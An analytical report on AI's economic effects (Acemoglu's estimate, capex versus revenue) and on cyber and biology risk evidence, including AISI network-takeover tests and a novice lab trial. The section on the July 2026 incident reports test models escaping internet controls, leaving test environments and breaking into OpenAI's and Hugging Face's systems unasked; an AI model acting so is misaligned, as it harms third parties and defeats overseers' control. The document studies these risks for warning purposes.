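Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the American economy. He assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that work within ten years, which is 4.6% of all work. He averages the results of experiments on writing and customer support to estimate a 27% saving in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66%, over the ten years. He lowers this to about 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he expects later tasks to be harder.

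The multiplication is hard to dispute, so the argument is about the inputs. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which interprets images, and may not apply to chatbots or programming agents. The experiments used chatbots from around 2022 and 2023. Cho and colleagues report that gains in the customer support study were very uneven, at 15% on average but about 36% for novices. Acemoglu's figure also leaves out any new products or scientific discoveries that AI might bring.

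More generous inputs give a larger estimate, but still not an enormous one. If firms used AI for half of the exposed work and saved twice as much on it, the gain would be 0.199 × 0.5 × 0.288, or about 2.9% over ten years. For the economy to grow 10% a year, as some people in Silicon Valley predict, AI would have to do far more than a fifth of its work. That could happen if the benchmark trend continues and carries over to other kinds of work. Acemoglu's calculation can't rule this out because it assumes AI's abilities are roughly fixed.

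His estimate and the benchmarks could both be right, because AI could be very good at programming, which few people do for a living, and still add little to the economy. In that case the different-questions explanation would be correct, and the small national effect would not be evidence about whether an AI system can break into a hospital network.

Acemoglu's forecast is also easier to test than the usual delay argument, because it gives a number and a date. Someone who says only that the gains are still to come can treat every flat year as part of the delay. If they cite the 40-year delay for electric motors as the precedent, no statistic before about 2060 could refute them. As Delo puts it, a slow response proves neither that the technology has failed nor that a leap will come. Sceptics have some of the same freedom, since they can attribute each rise in productivity to hoarding or investment.

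National figures could test only the bolder forecasts. Acemoglu's 0.66% over ten years is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The latest revisions and one additional quarter added three times that much to average growth since 2019, so nobody will be able to tell his predicted effect apart from zero. Furman expects growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. That increase would be visible within several years, but economists would still have to show that AI caused it.

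## What does revenue lagging capital spending say about AI capability?

National statistics may take years to show how much AI adds to the economy, but the companies that sell AI and computing power report their spending every quarter, and some report their AI revenue. In late 2026, their spending was several times the revenue they could trace to AI. This gap is only weak evidence that AI is less capable than its benchmark scores suggest, because it could also have arisen if companies built too early, charged too little, or had too few chips to meet demand.

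### Spending and revenue in late 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the whole year total $720 billion to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (PYMNTS, 2026) includes Oracle and reports $230.4 billion for the latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than the five companies' operations brought in. Some of this money has little to do with AI. About a third of Amazon's $78.7 billion, for example, went to businesses other than its cloud division.

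Few companies report AI revenue separately. Anthropic's figures are the most reliable, because it had to file accounts with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The filing also gives a net loss of about $104 billion for nine months. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026) explains that most of this loss is an accounting effect, caused by a rise in the value of bonds Anthropic had issued that convert into its shares. The operating loss, which excludes this effect, was $567 million in the third quarter.

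Microsoft and Amazon are the only large cloud companies that disclose AI revenue. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* (2026), an opinion article, puts their combined run rate at $60 billion to $70 billion. Adding this to Anthropic's revenue would count some money twice, because Anthropic uses some of its revenue to buy computing from Amazon.

OpenAI's revenue is harder to establish. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said it was nearing $70 billion a year. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion instead. She attributes the gap to a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic record sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for Anthropic's AI and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the $30 as an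 expense. For certain sales of this kind, OpenAI would record only its $70 share as revenue. Investors wanted a figure for OpenAI that used Anthropic's method, and that figure was close to $70 billion.

Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) describes a different calculation, in which investors took $40 billion for August and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. In both accounts, the $70 billion came from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has since said publicly that the company's run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). $50 billion is therefore the better figure for OpenAI's own revenue. For a comparison with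 Anthropic, $70 billion may be fairer. It would put the two companies about level, because Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion.

| Figure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by four companies, third quarter of 2026 | Over $210 billion | Company reports |
| Capital spending by the same companies, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Company forecasts |
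| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter | $16.96 billion | Regulatory filing |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of July | $65 billion | Press reports |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's run rate on Anthropic's method, September | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources |
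| Microsoft's and Amazon's AI run rate, combined | $60–70 billion | Company disclosures, as The Business Times gives them |

The $65 billion run rate for Anthropic comes from Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026). It is consistent with the revenue Anthropic later filed, so a run rate reported in the press isn't necessarily wrong.

### What the equipment has to earn

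Whether revenue on this scale is enough depends on how long the equipment lasts and what return its owners want. If they want to recover the cost in equal yearly amounts, as with a mortgage, each year has to bring in

A = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the price of the equipment, r the yearly return and n its life in years. For $700 billion of equipment that lasts five years, at a 12% return, this gives

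A = 700 × 0.12 / (1 − 1.12^−5) ≈ 194

or about $194 billion a year. The owners need that much after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs, so their revenue has to be higher.

The result depends heavily on how long the assets are assumed to last. Google told investors that about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If everything lasted six years, the yearly amount would fall to $170 billion. With Google's mix and an average of 20 years for the buildings, it would be about $143 billion. But The Business Times warns that a chip may stay profitable for only two to five years because newer chips outperform it so quickly. If everything lasted three years, the owners would need $291 billion a year.

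If the companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, the five-year calculation requires another $277 billion a year, bringing the total for the two years of spending to $472 billion a year. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $118 billion a year. Adding Microsoft's and Amazon's AI revenue brings this to at most $188 billion, some of it counted twice. Only part of the developers' revenue reaches the owners of the equipment. Judging by Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic's computing costs were about $10 billion in the third quarter, or roughly 60% of its revenue.

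The total also leaves out Google and Meta, which don't disclose their AI revenue. Amazon says that customers who invest in AI also buy more of its ordinary cloud services, and it doesn't label those sales as AI. Disclosed revenue is below what one year's equipment has to earn, but the gap could close, since one of the industry's largest sellers grew about twelvefold in a year. The investment could pay off if revenue keeps growing several times faster than spending, but it will lose a great deal of money if growth slows soon.

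Gartner, a research and advisory firm, estimated in October 2026 that the owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion in revenue to cover the capital spending already announced, its financing and a 12% return (ITPro, *Data centre and cloud shares slide amid AI gloom*, 2026). It forecasts revenue of no more than $3.6 trillion by 2030, 42% of the amount needed. It assumes that AI providers spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. It predicts that companies with significant infrastructure of their own will earn less than half of all AI revenue, because most AI-only companies rent their computing. On Gartner's figures, companies may have to write off more than $3.5 trillion by the end of 2030 (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

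The $8.5 trillion depends on announced plans, which companies can cancel if customers don't appear. The $3.6 trillion is Gartner's forecast of how quickly customers will buy AI services. Gartner did not derive it from tests of what AI can do, so the shortfall is not additional evidence about capability. Part of the shortfall is also due to timing, since Gartner thinks revenue could reach the required level in 2032 at the earliest.

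### The fall in AI shares

Many investors shared these doubts in autumn 2026. In the month to 23 October, an index of chip companies' shares fell by 14%, and shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell by more than 38%. Shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by almost 13% on 29 October, its worst trading day ever (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Investors sold heavily again in late November (ABC News, 2026, *Global stocks are mixed as AI shares tumble*). On 4 December the main South Korean index, which includes two large makers of memory chips, fell by 5% after news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing (Park, 2026, *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns*).

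Share prices depend on too many other things to measure AI's abilities. Alphabet's shares fell just after it reported that its cloud revenue had more than doubled, because total revenue and profit missed forecasts and growth in search advertising had slowed. The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026) also mentions rising bond yields and the prospect of higher American interest rates, which make borrowing for data centres more expensive. Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price soon after the company went public, then rose to 45% above it, though its AI systems can't have become much worse and then much better in that time.

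Companies buying AI were also less worried than investors. In a Bank of America survey that PYMNTS cites, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. But when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies between May and July, none planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it. The executives answered before the autumn sell-off and might answer differently now.

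### How a technology can succeed while investors lose

AI could be highly capable and still be a bad investment. Even if the investment pays off, the companies that built the data centres may not keep the profit. Railways and fibre-optic cable show how this can happen.

Britain's railway mania collapsed in 1847 and ruined thousands of investors, but the railways went on to transform the economy. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent roughly $500 billion on networks because they expected internet traffic to grow much faster than it did. By 2001, customers were using only a few percent of the fibre in the American networks, and WorldCom, Global Crossing and dozens of other companies later collapsed. The fibre worked throughout, and it carries internet traffic today. Anyone who judged the internet's technical potential by its builders' returns in 2001 would have badly underestimated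 it.

These examples show that investors can lose money on a technology that works, but not that AI will follow the same course. Chips also lose their value within years, unlike railways and cables. Buyers who got bankrupt fibre networks cheaply could wait for demand to catch up, but AI chips won't be worth using after ten years. This makes AI data centres a riskier investment than fibre was, but it doesn't make the AI systems any less capable.

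The profit can also go to different companies. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, divide the industry into layers, including chips, cloud computing, AI developers and applications, and find solid profits in some and signs of overvaluation in others. Nvidia, the leading supplier of AI chips, earns money when a data-centre owner buys them, whether or not the owner later finds customers. If AI developers compete by cutting prices, most of the benefit may go to users.

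For the office that has to warn hospitals, only AI capability matters. If a data-centre company went bankrupt, the danger would remain, because a new owner could keep the same chips running. The bankruptcy might even make computing cheaper for attackers, as the collapse of the telecommunications companies made fibre cheaper.

### Why revenue can understate capability

Revenue is price times quantity, and prices can fall while capability rises. Suppose a developer charges $10 for a task and sells a million of them, for $10 million in revenue. A year later, its new system does the task equally well for $1, and customers buy eight million. Revenue falls 20% even though the AI does eight times as much work. Price cuts of this size are plausible, since Meta expects to make its Muse system more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

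A shortage of computing power also limits sales. Microsoft's chief financial officer said in October that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". Anthropic obtained $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than longer contracts, and named this as a main reason for its operating loss. A company with spare capacity would be unlikely to pay such prices. When a shortage limits sales, revenue depends on how fast builders can finish data centres and connect them to power.

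Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet also have nearly $1.7 trillion of signed contracts for services they haven't yet delivered. These contracts suggest unmet demand, though much of it may come from AI developers rather than the businesses that use AI. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and OpenAI around $750 billion. Some of this will go to other suppliers, such as Oracle, so it's unclear how much of the $1.7 trillion comes from these two developers. Both based their commitments on their own forecasts of demand.

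People who use a free chatbot bring in no subscription revenue, however much it helps them. OpenAI now shows advertisements in ChatGPT, with a run rate of $3 billion, but advertisers pay for people's attention, so this income is a poor measure of how well ChatGPT answers. A system that its developer withholds brings in no revenue. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed to meet the company's safety standards. This gap is particularly serious for a warning system, which most needs to detect the systems that developers consider too dangerous to sell.

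### Why revenue can overstate capability

Suppliers sometimes finance their own customers. If a chip company invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it all on that company's chips, the chip company's revenue rises by $10 billion even if no bank, hospital or shop has bought an AI service. According to The Business Times, Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill data centres with Nvidia's chips, and has guaranteed up to $105 billion in leases on a site for OpenAI. Nvidia also owns part of CoreWeave and has agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. Oracle has a contract worth around $300 billion to supply computing to OpenAI, which is still losing billions of dollars a year.

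These arrangements mainly inflate the revenue of chip and cloud companies. They could also inflate an AI developer's sales if investors' money let it sell below cost. Anthropic's operating loss was about 3% of revenue in the third quarter, so customers covered nearly all of its operating costs, which limits how much of its revenue could come from such subsidy. OpenAI loses far more money on less revenue, so subsidy may account for more of its sales.

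Companies also buy AI to find out whether it is useful. This spending counts as revenue immediately but may disappear if the trial fails. Anthropic's existing customers had increased their spending about ninefold in a year, which is one sign that most of its revenue doesn't come from trials. Some other sales may not last, because rival developers buy access to Anthropic's systems and use the answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. Anthropic is trying to limit this and will lose the revenue if it succeeds. But the rivals bought the answers because Anthropic's systems were good, so the sales were evidence of capability even if they were poor evidence of future profit.

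Customers can also be wrong about how much a product helps them. Most of the programmers in METR's 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down on average, and any subscriptions they paid for would have counted as revenue. Paying for a tool is better evidence that it helps than saying so in a survey, because paying costs the customer money, but both can rest on the same mistaken belief.

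### Why capital spending records expectations

A company that orders a data centre is betting on what customers will want when it opens. Meta's leases on new data centres in Texas and Louisiana begin in 2028 and 2029, and nobody can yet test the AI systems that will run there. Executives may know more than outsiders about the systems their companies are developing, so their plans deserve some weight as informed opinions. But executives also have other reasons to spend, such as fear of losing customers to a competitor.

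Capital spending can change for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. In October Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. A shortage of memory chips can raise spending by making the same number of servers more expensive. Barclays analysts suspect that such price rises, rather than a shift to AI, explain much of the recent revenue at companies that sell servers to businesses.

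Chips also contribute nothing until they are in use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that the company could end up with chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power or space. Once chips are running, developers can use them to train larger systems, so high spending today may well lead to more capable AI later. But spending doesn't measure what current systems can do. The gap between spending and revenue therefore reflects the difference between how much builders expect from AI in a few years and how much customers are paying for the AI they can use now.

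### Testing revenue as a measure of capability

Revenue nevertheless has some advantages over a benchmark. A developer can't raise it by training on leaked test answers, and it has no maximum score. It also reflects many kinds of work, including work that no benchmark covers. In August 2026 AI Futures, a forecasting group, tied roughly tenfold growth in revenue to a rise of 15 points on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. As a formula,

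R₂/R₁ = 10^(ΔE/15)

where R₁ and R₂ are revenue at the start and end of a period and ΔE is the number of points the index gains. At Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year, revenue should grow 8.6 times a year.

Anthropic comes fairly close. Its revenue grew about twelvefold in 2025, to $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and about twelvefold again between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. By the formula, that corresponds to 16 points a year. The fit is much worse from one quarter to the next. (The first two revenue figures in the table follow from the totals and growth rates that Anthropic has published.)

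| Quarter | Anthropic's revenue | Growth over the previous quarter | Index points by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.0 billion | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| First, 2026 | $4.7 billion | 2.3 times | 5.5 |
| Second, 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| Third, 2026 | $17.0 billion | 1.5 times | 2.5 |

Epoch's trend is 3.5 points a quarter. If revenue measured capability, AI would have improved much faster than that in the first half of 2026, then slowed by more than half in the summer. The shortage of computing is a simpler explanation for the slowdown in revenue growth, since Anthropic was paying extra for capacity at the time. A warning system that used quarterly revenue would have wrongly registered the chip shortage as slower progress in AI.

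OpenAI fits less well. At 14 points a year, its run rate should have grown from $50 billion at the end of September to about $72 billion at the end of November. According to the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, it stayed at $50 billion. OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter was about $62 billion, so the company was planning for slower growth than the formula predicts. The sources largely blame a weak reception for GPT-6.2, its newest model. If they are right, revenue responded to how good customers thought the model was. But customers compare a model with its rivals, so one developer's sales can stall while the best available AI keeps improving. The combined revenue of all developers would be a better test, but differences in accounting make it hard to calculate.

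The formula's good yearly fit for Anthropic is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many AI-related quantities have grown quickly and a rule could match any of them to the index. The four cloud companies' capital spending grew by 84% in the year to the third quarter, so a rule that ties each 15 points to a 1.9-fold rise in spending would fit that year perfectly, although spending doesn't measure ability. Anthropic is also a favourable choice because it overtook OpenAI during the period. The formula would have stronger support if revenue and the index sped up and slowed down together, but the quarterly figures show little sign of that.

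The relationship can't last long. If Anthropic's revenue grew 8.6-fold each year from its current $68 billion, it would reach about $580 billion in autumn 2027 and $5 trillion a year later. That is twice the $2.5 trillion that The Business Times describes as more than the whole technology sector earns today. Because customers have limited money, revenue growth would have to slow within about two years even if AI kept improving as fast as before. Anyone still using the formula would then wrongly report a slowdown in capability.

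Revenue is more useful for checking whether benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Customers who had already tried Anthropic's systems went on to spend about nine times as much, which would be surprising if benchmark scores had little to do with useful work. Slow growth is much harder to interpret, since falling prices, scarce chips, a better competitor or weak AI could all cause it. Total sales are also less useful to the hospital office because they combine every use of AI, so a rise might come entirely from people writing emails and spreadsheets. OpenAI is preparing models for cybersecurity customers, and those customers' purchases would be more relevant. But OpenAI can sell such a model only after building it, so OpenAI's tests could alert the office before the first sale.

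## Can AI become dangerous before it becomes productive?

Productivity is an average, so AI can raise it noticeably across a country only if many people use AI and gain from it. But some harms require just one capable system and one person willing to misuse it. Others may not require a malicious user, because the system does something its developer never asked for.

Suppose one worker in 10,000 starts using an AI system that doubles their output. National productivity rises by 0.01%, which is too little for any statistical office to detect. But if that person's work is breaking into hospital networks, they can now carry out twice as many break-ins, and the harm to hospitals will be noticeable. A small effect on average productivity is therefore weak evidence that AI is safe.

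Several of the obstacles that hold back productivity also don't apply to an attacker. No maintainer reviews the attacker's code, and no customer has to find time for the product. Unreliability matters less too. A firm would hardly keep a programmer whose work failed seven times in ten, but an attacker who can retry cheaply may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

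P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.3, ten attempts give a 97% chance. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a failed one can alert the defenders.

A reasonable objection is that AI too unreliable for office work may also be too unreliable for attacks, which often require a long chain of steps in an unfamiliar system. If so, the disappointing field evidence would be reassuring. Attackers also face bottlenecks, such as getting into a network and staying unnoticed. The evidence from cybersecurity mostly goes against this objection, while the evidence from biology gives it some support.

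### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The AI system starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best system, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

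AISI then built harder networks, including one called Zero Energy. The designers had planted weaknesses in The Last Ones that lead to a takeover, but Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route, so the AI has to find its own. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two had done so.

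| Network | AI system | Reported | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
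| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, which adds that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had at first counted two successes for GPT-5.5. Chance could easily explain the difference between three successes and six in ten attempts each, but not the difference between none and all on Zero Energy.

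The attacks were also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Both simulations are easier than a well-defended real network. The Last Ones has no defenders or security software, and the AI isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection, but no person or AI responds to its alerts. One of the usual Windows protections was switched off for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep off limits. The network is also small, with no real users or cloud services. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for defending networks, said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. But he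 thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*). A hospital with old equipment and a small IT department may have more in common with The Last Ones.

Other evaluators have been more cautious. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested systems on a separate set of simulated networks in June, found them far from reliable attackers. Their results varied a lot from run to run, they struggled with long chains of steps, and they left warning signals when the network had defences. Similar weaknesses limit AI at work, so in June the reply above still had some force. Those tests came before GPT-6 Astra, which the security company Irregular did test. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against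 fully hardened targets. This need not contradict AISI's result, because evaluators can mean different things by "hardened".

### Who can use such a system

AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. OpenAI reports that in its own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one attempt in twelve, and an attacker can rephrase a refused request. However, OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

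Such safeguards protect much less once anyone can download a comparable model, run it privately and remove its restrictions. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best restricted ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model AISI had tested. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which discusses a later British and American test of the downloadable model Kimi K3, concludes that AI intrusion into weakly defended networks is "no longer confined to a small set of closed models".

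If the lag stays at four to seven months, downloadable models would match April's Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. Dangerous capability can spread through such models even if no more firms adopt AI for ordinary work.

### Did the tests give warning?

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming agent, Claude Code. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about thirty organizations and broke into a few. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six key decisions in each attack. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as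 secret. At the time, only around 9% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services.

Anthropic writes that its evaluations had already shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, and that it had recently argued AI was becoming useful for real attacks. It wrote this two months after detecting the campaign, so it is weak evidence of an advance warning. Anyone waiting for a complete takeover of AISI's simulated network would have had no warning, because no system managed one until seven months after Anthropic detected the campaign. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released shortly after the detection, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, under a deliberately tight limit on how much text it could process.

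In this case, a test of what AI can do alone understated the danger. The spies didn't need a system that could complete an attack unaided, because they could choose the targets and make the hardest decisions themselves. The hospital office would also understate the danger if it asked only whether AI can break in without human help. AISI's Zero Energy test doesn't solve this problem, because it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

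In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of several models, they got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards. Because the model was for internal use only, the danger it posed could not have shown up in surveys of firms, productivity statistics or sales figures.

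AISI's tests had shown three months earlier that AI could take over a weakly defended network. The tests could not show whether a system would attack without being asked, because AISI had instructed the models to attack. Signs that a system might do so were in OpenAI's own records. The behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the breach, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs of models exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, and failed to act on them.

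GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, yet a model of similar scale helped break into a real company. The comparison is loose because both the models and the targets differed. Still, it suggests that failing a hard test is poor evidence that a model is harmless, since a real target may be easier than the test.

Evaluators also underestimated how fast the capability would grow. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading systems exceeded even that trend. Zero Energy was then beaten within the year. The measurements were useful, but anyone who planned around the forecasts would have had less time than expected.

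OpenAI's own risk ratings did somewhat better in cybersecurity. Under its safety rules, a system is rated Critical in this field if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule this out for Astra, and in September it rated Astra Critical. AISI's independent result, which fits that rating, came almost three months later.

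### A rise in ordinary attacks

The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which have interrupted services. The timing fits the spread of downloadable models, but the attacks the NCSC describes would not require very capable ones. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that ordinary criminals lacked. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attacks became faster, more persistent and cheaper. It also reports that the prime minister blamed AI for a November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, though forensic investigation has not yet established this.

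This kind of harm depends on criminals, rather than firms, adopting AI. It resembles a productivity gain because AI makes an existing activity cheaper. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, expects an unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale (The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). A score on a difficult simulated network is not very informative about this risk, because the attacks need volume more than skill.

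### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI's high test scores in biology raised the fear that it could teach untrained people to make dangerous viruses. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of practical virology questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities. The leading models also score far above the experts' 38% on AISI's biology questions.

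Developers responded to the risk of AI-assisted biological threats before anyone had tested it in a laboratory. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" risk in biology, the level for systems that could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and described the rating as a precaution.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that was under way at the time. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3, with the safety filters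 off. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The participants attempted five tasks. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) formed the core sequence, which resembles making a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance.

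The results on single tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to combine the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helped a little, but it may have made no difference or moderately reduced success.

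Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the contrast with the test scores. First, experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often recommended incorrect sequences and materials, and the group with AI requested the right materials no more often than the group without it. Second, the novices may have used AI badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded a picture, although heavier users did no better in cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

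This supports the overstatement explanation better than anything in cybersecurity does. But the different-questions explanation also fits, because the virology test measured whether a model could answer an expert's question, while the trial measured whether a novice could carry out the work.

### What the trial could have missed

So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but only 6.6% of the group without AI finished. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion to about 12%. Even if AI had tripled the odds, raising completion to about 17%, the trial would have missed the effect about one time in four.

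Counting steps was more sensitive than counting completions. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AISI's step counts were also more sensitive, showing that Claude Opus 4.6 had got halfway through The Last Ones before any system finished it, whereas the published Zero Energy results went from no successes with one model to success on every attempt with the next.

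The trial also measured an average, so it shares some of the weakness of productivity figures. Danger may depend on the most able or persistent person in a thousand, and the 77 participants who had AI are too few to show much about someone that rare. A trained biologist might gain more than any novice, because experts can spot a model's errors.

In other ways the trial was easier than a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work. Completing the core sequence therefore doesn't show that someone could make a dangerous virus alone.

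The trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because models and people's skill with them will improve. A very large effect looks unlikely for novices using that summer's chatbots, so OpenAI's "High" rating in biology seems less well supported than its later cyber rating. But the trial doesn't clearly show that the biology rating was a false alarm, because it could not exclude a moderate effect and ChatGPT agent is not among the systems that Hong and colleagues list.

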